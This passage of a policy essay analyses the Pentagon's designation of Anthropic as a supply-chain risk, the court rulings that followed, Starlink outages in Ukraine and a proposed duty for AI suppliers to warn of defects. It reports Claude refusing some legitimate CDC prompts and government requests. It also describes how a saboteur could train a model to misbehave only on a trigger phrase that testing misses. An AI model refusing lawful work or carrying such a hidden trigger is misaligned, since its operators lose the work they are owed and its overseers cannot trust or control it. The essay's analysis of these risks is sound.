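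The fear that Anthropic would have an approval role came from a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Even so, requiring a call would have worked badly in battle, because missile crews cannot always reach their own headquarters and would be no more likely to reach Anthropic.

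Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. That case is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave on a classified network, but it shows that restrictions meant for one group of customers can obstruct another with a legitimate purpose.

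Anthropic says it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the model is in use on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before it is installed. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future model in advance.

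Testing can partly address that fear. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, a test of 500 requests has about a 61 per cent chance of missing the problem, while a test of 3,000 has about a 5 per cent chance. A saboteur could still train a model to misbehave only when a request contains a particular phrase, which testers would be unlikely to include. The Pentagon would face that risk with any supplier, and a company planning sabotage would have little reason to raise its objections in contract talks.

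### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced the ban, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk rating.

The government's conduct also undermined its case. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

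Section 3252, the law before Lin, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that it covers covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, because Michael wrote the risk assessment that the under secretary for intelligence was required to provide.

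Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not give suppliers a right to stop their software, or even to have their restrictions accepted, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge it in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

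The 2018 act is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to decline tasks counted as manipulation. According to an AP report carried by myMotherLode, the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

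Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Katsas also relied on past events: Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin had described what was probably the same episode as a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked another vendor. Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

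The majority's best-known passage, which Military Times quotes, warns of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* shows that Katsas was concerned about training, although the passage alone sounds as if it is about the company switching its models off. He wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, a "critical defense system" that used Claude might "fail to engage". The majority can therefore be right about the risk even if Anthropic has no way to switch Claude off.

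Any supplier's model might fail in this way. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Replacing Claude removes Anthropic's two restrictions, but the new model may also refuse a lawful request or carry it out incorrectly. A commander who needs an interceptor to launch within seconds should have a way to fire it without relying on a language model.

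Both courts can be right about the designations because the laws are worded differently, but they disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its speech, whereas the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind, meaning deliberate subversion or deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

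According to National Law Review, the ruling could reach ordinary commercial features. A company that can cut off customers who don't pay can also deny the government its service, and one that can send updates can alter its product. The government has not announced that it will use the law this way. But a supplier that wants military business now has a reason not to build an emergency stop into its product, even one meant only for a dangerous fault.

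Henderson's reading seems better. If "manipulate" covers any change to how a product works, it also covers ordinary engineering, and Congress would have had little need to mention sabotage or malice. The majority has a stronger point about who should weigh the dangers, since the president and the defence secretary, not a software company, answer for a failed operation.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Its main arguments were that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor, that the Pentagon skipped the required notice, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation, according to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, a summary of the petition and of CNBC's reporting by The Vanguard USA, a little-known outlet. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case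 raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies may use it.

### What a supplier can and cannot see

None of the judges had to decide whether a supplier should be able to stop its software because the software is faulty. There is a reasonable case that it should, because a supplier with many customers will often encounter a defect first. Suppose a new defect appears once in 10,000 requests. A headquarters that makes 500 requests a day will encounter it about once every 20 days and may not recognise it. If the supplier's other customers make five million requests a day, they will encounter it about 500 times on the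 first day.

This advantage covers only defects that the military and commercial versions share, not errors in the military's data. If Anthropic had examined Claude just before the Minab strike, it would probably have found nothing relevant, because the error was in an old target record that the company could not see.

A supplier also does not know whether a headquarters is writing a routine report or defending itself against drones, so it cannot estimate how much harm a delay would do. AFPI, an advocacy group that backed the government in the Washington case, objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection is much stronger against a shutdown in mid-operation than against a contract restriction that both sides agreed to beforehand, because a commander can plan around the restriction.

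Commercial interests could distort a supplier's decision about whether to stop its software. A company preparing to sell shares may be slow to admit that its product is defective, or quick to stop a use that embarrasses the company even if the software is working properly. Anthropic cited safety and civil liberties, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that it profited from the dispute, but a rule on stopping has to work for every supplier.

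### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, unlike Anthropic, runs the service it sells. Ukrainian forces use its Starlink satellites to send messages, drone video and target data, and the company can end coverage of an area from its own offices.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered Starlink service cut in areas including parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022, as Ukraine was retaking territory from Russia. Citing three people familiar with the order, Reuters said at least 100 terminals lost service, drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

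Musk had voiced fears at about that time that Ukrainian advances might provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. If that was his reason for the stop, he was responding to the risk of escalation, not to a fault or bad data. Governments normally judge that risk, using intelligence that a company lacks.

People often confuse this report with another episode from 2022, when Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched the coverage off, then corrected himself. Refusing to extend a service can also stop an operation, but it does not cut off a connection soldiers are already using.

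An accident can have the same effect as an order. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours, which SpaceX blamed on its internal network software. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that service was down along the entire front, and that units carried out combat missions without live video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. He concluded that Ukraine needed other means of communication.

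Brovdi's account shows why a supplier cannot assume a shutdown is safe. The attacks continued, but commanders could no longer watch them, which would have made it harder to notice that a target had changed and to call off the strike.

The Pentagon agreed in 2023 to pay for some of Ukraine's Starlink service. A contract can forbid a supplier from deliberately cutting off service, but it cannot prevent a software failure. To stay connected during such a failure, forces need a second network that does not depend on the same company.

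### A duty to warn

A supplier could instead have a duty to report dangerous defects, while the military kept the power to pause. Suppose 100 headquarters use a model, five of them are under drone attack, and a newly discovered defect has a 30 per cent chance of causing a wrongful attack at each of the 100. With the losses used earlier for a division's network, leaving the model running causes an expected loss of 27 at every headquarters. Pausing it causes a loss of 7 at a quiet headquarters and 140 at one under attack.

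| Response to the defect | Total expected loss |
|---|---|
| The supplier says nothing | 2,700 |
| The supplier shuts the model off everywhere | 1,365 |
| The supplier warns, and each headquarters makes the better choice | 800 |

A warning works best because it combines what the supplier knows about the model with what each commander knows about the battle. But if fewer than about 70 per cent of the quiet headquarters pause after the warning, the shutdown causes less harm. Commanders reportedly approved targets before the strikes on Iran despite warnings about old information, so a 70 per cent response can't be assumed.

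A bipartisan Senate bill would partly address this problem by creating new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors would have 72 hours to notify the Defense Department of anything that presents an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill is mainly about theft, sabotage and disloyal employees, but a serious defect in a model that helps choose targets would probably have to be reported too. The bill is with the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

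Seventy-two hours is far too long for a targeting system. At the pace of the first day of the Iran war, American forces would attack about 3,000 targets in that time. A supplier that finds a dangerous defect should call a duty office within an hour, even if it does not yet know the cause. It could give the model version, the tasks affected and a quick way to check for the problem, and send a full report later.

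The duty office would need to know which units use the model, since the supplier often will not. It would also need a direct line to the officials who can disconnect software and to the commanders who can halt attacks. Each of them should record their response to the warning. Two provisions of a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June would fit this arrangement. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, one would keep ultimate authority over the use of force with a designated human commander when weapons use AI, and the other would require records of how the military chose its targets.

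The Pentagon, in turn, has to tell a supplier how its model fails on classified networks. Otherwise, the supplier can warn only about faults it finds elsewhere. Reports could describe the error while leaving out the operation and the target.

A live service such as Starlink needs a narrow exception. If SpaceX found an intruder in its own network, it might have to isolate part of the network at once to protect everyone else. It should be allowed to do so only in a technical emergency, not because it fears escalation, and it should notify the affected forces immediately and restore service as soon as it fixes the fault.

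Any such duty would encourage companies to warn too often. A company that is penalized for silence but not for false alarms will report every oddity, and duty officers will learn to ignore its warnings. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by asking the company to estimate, with each warning, how likely the defect is and how serious it would be, and by comparing those estimates with what it later finds.

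Suppliers also have reasons to keep quiet. In his memo, Michael treated Anthropic as more dangerous because its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology." A supplier that has read the memo might wait to report a defect until it is certain, and by then the warning may be of little use. A law requiring suppliers to warn would therefore have to bar the Pentagon from excluding a supplier for a warning given in good faith.
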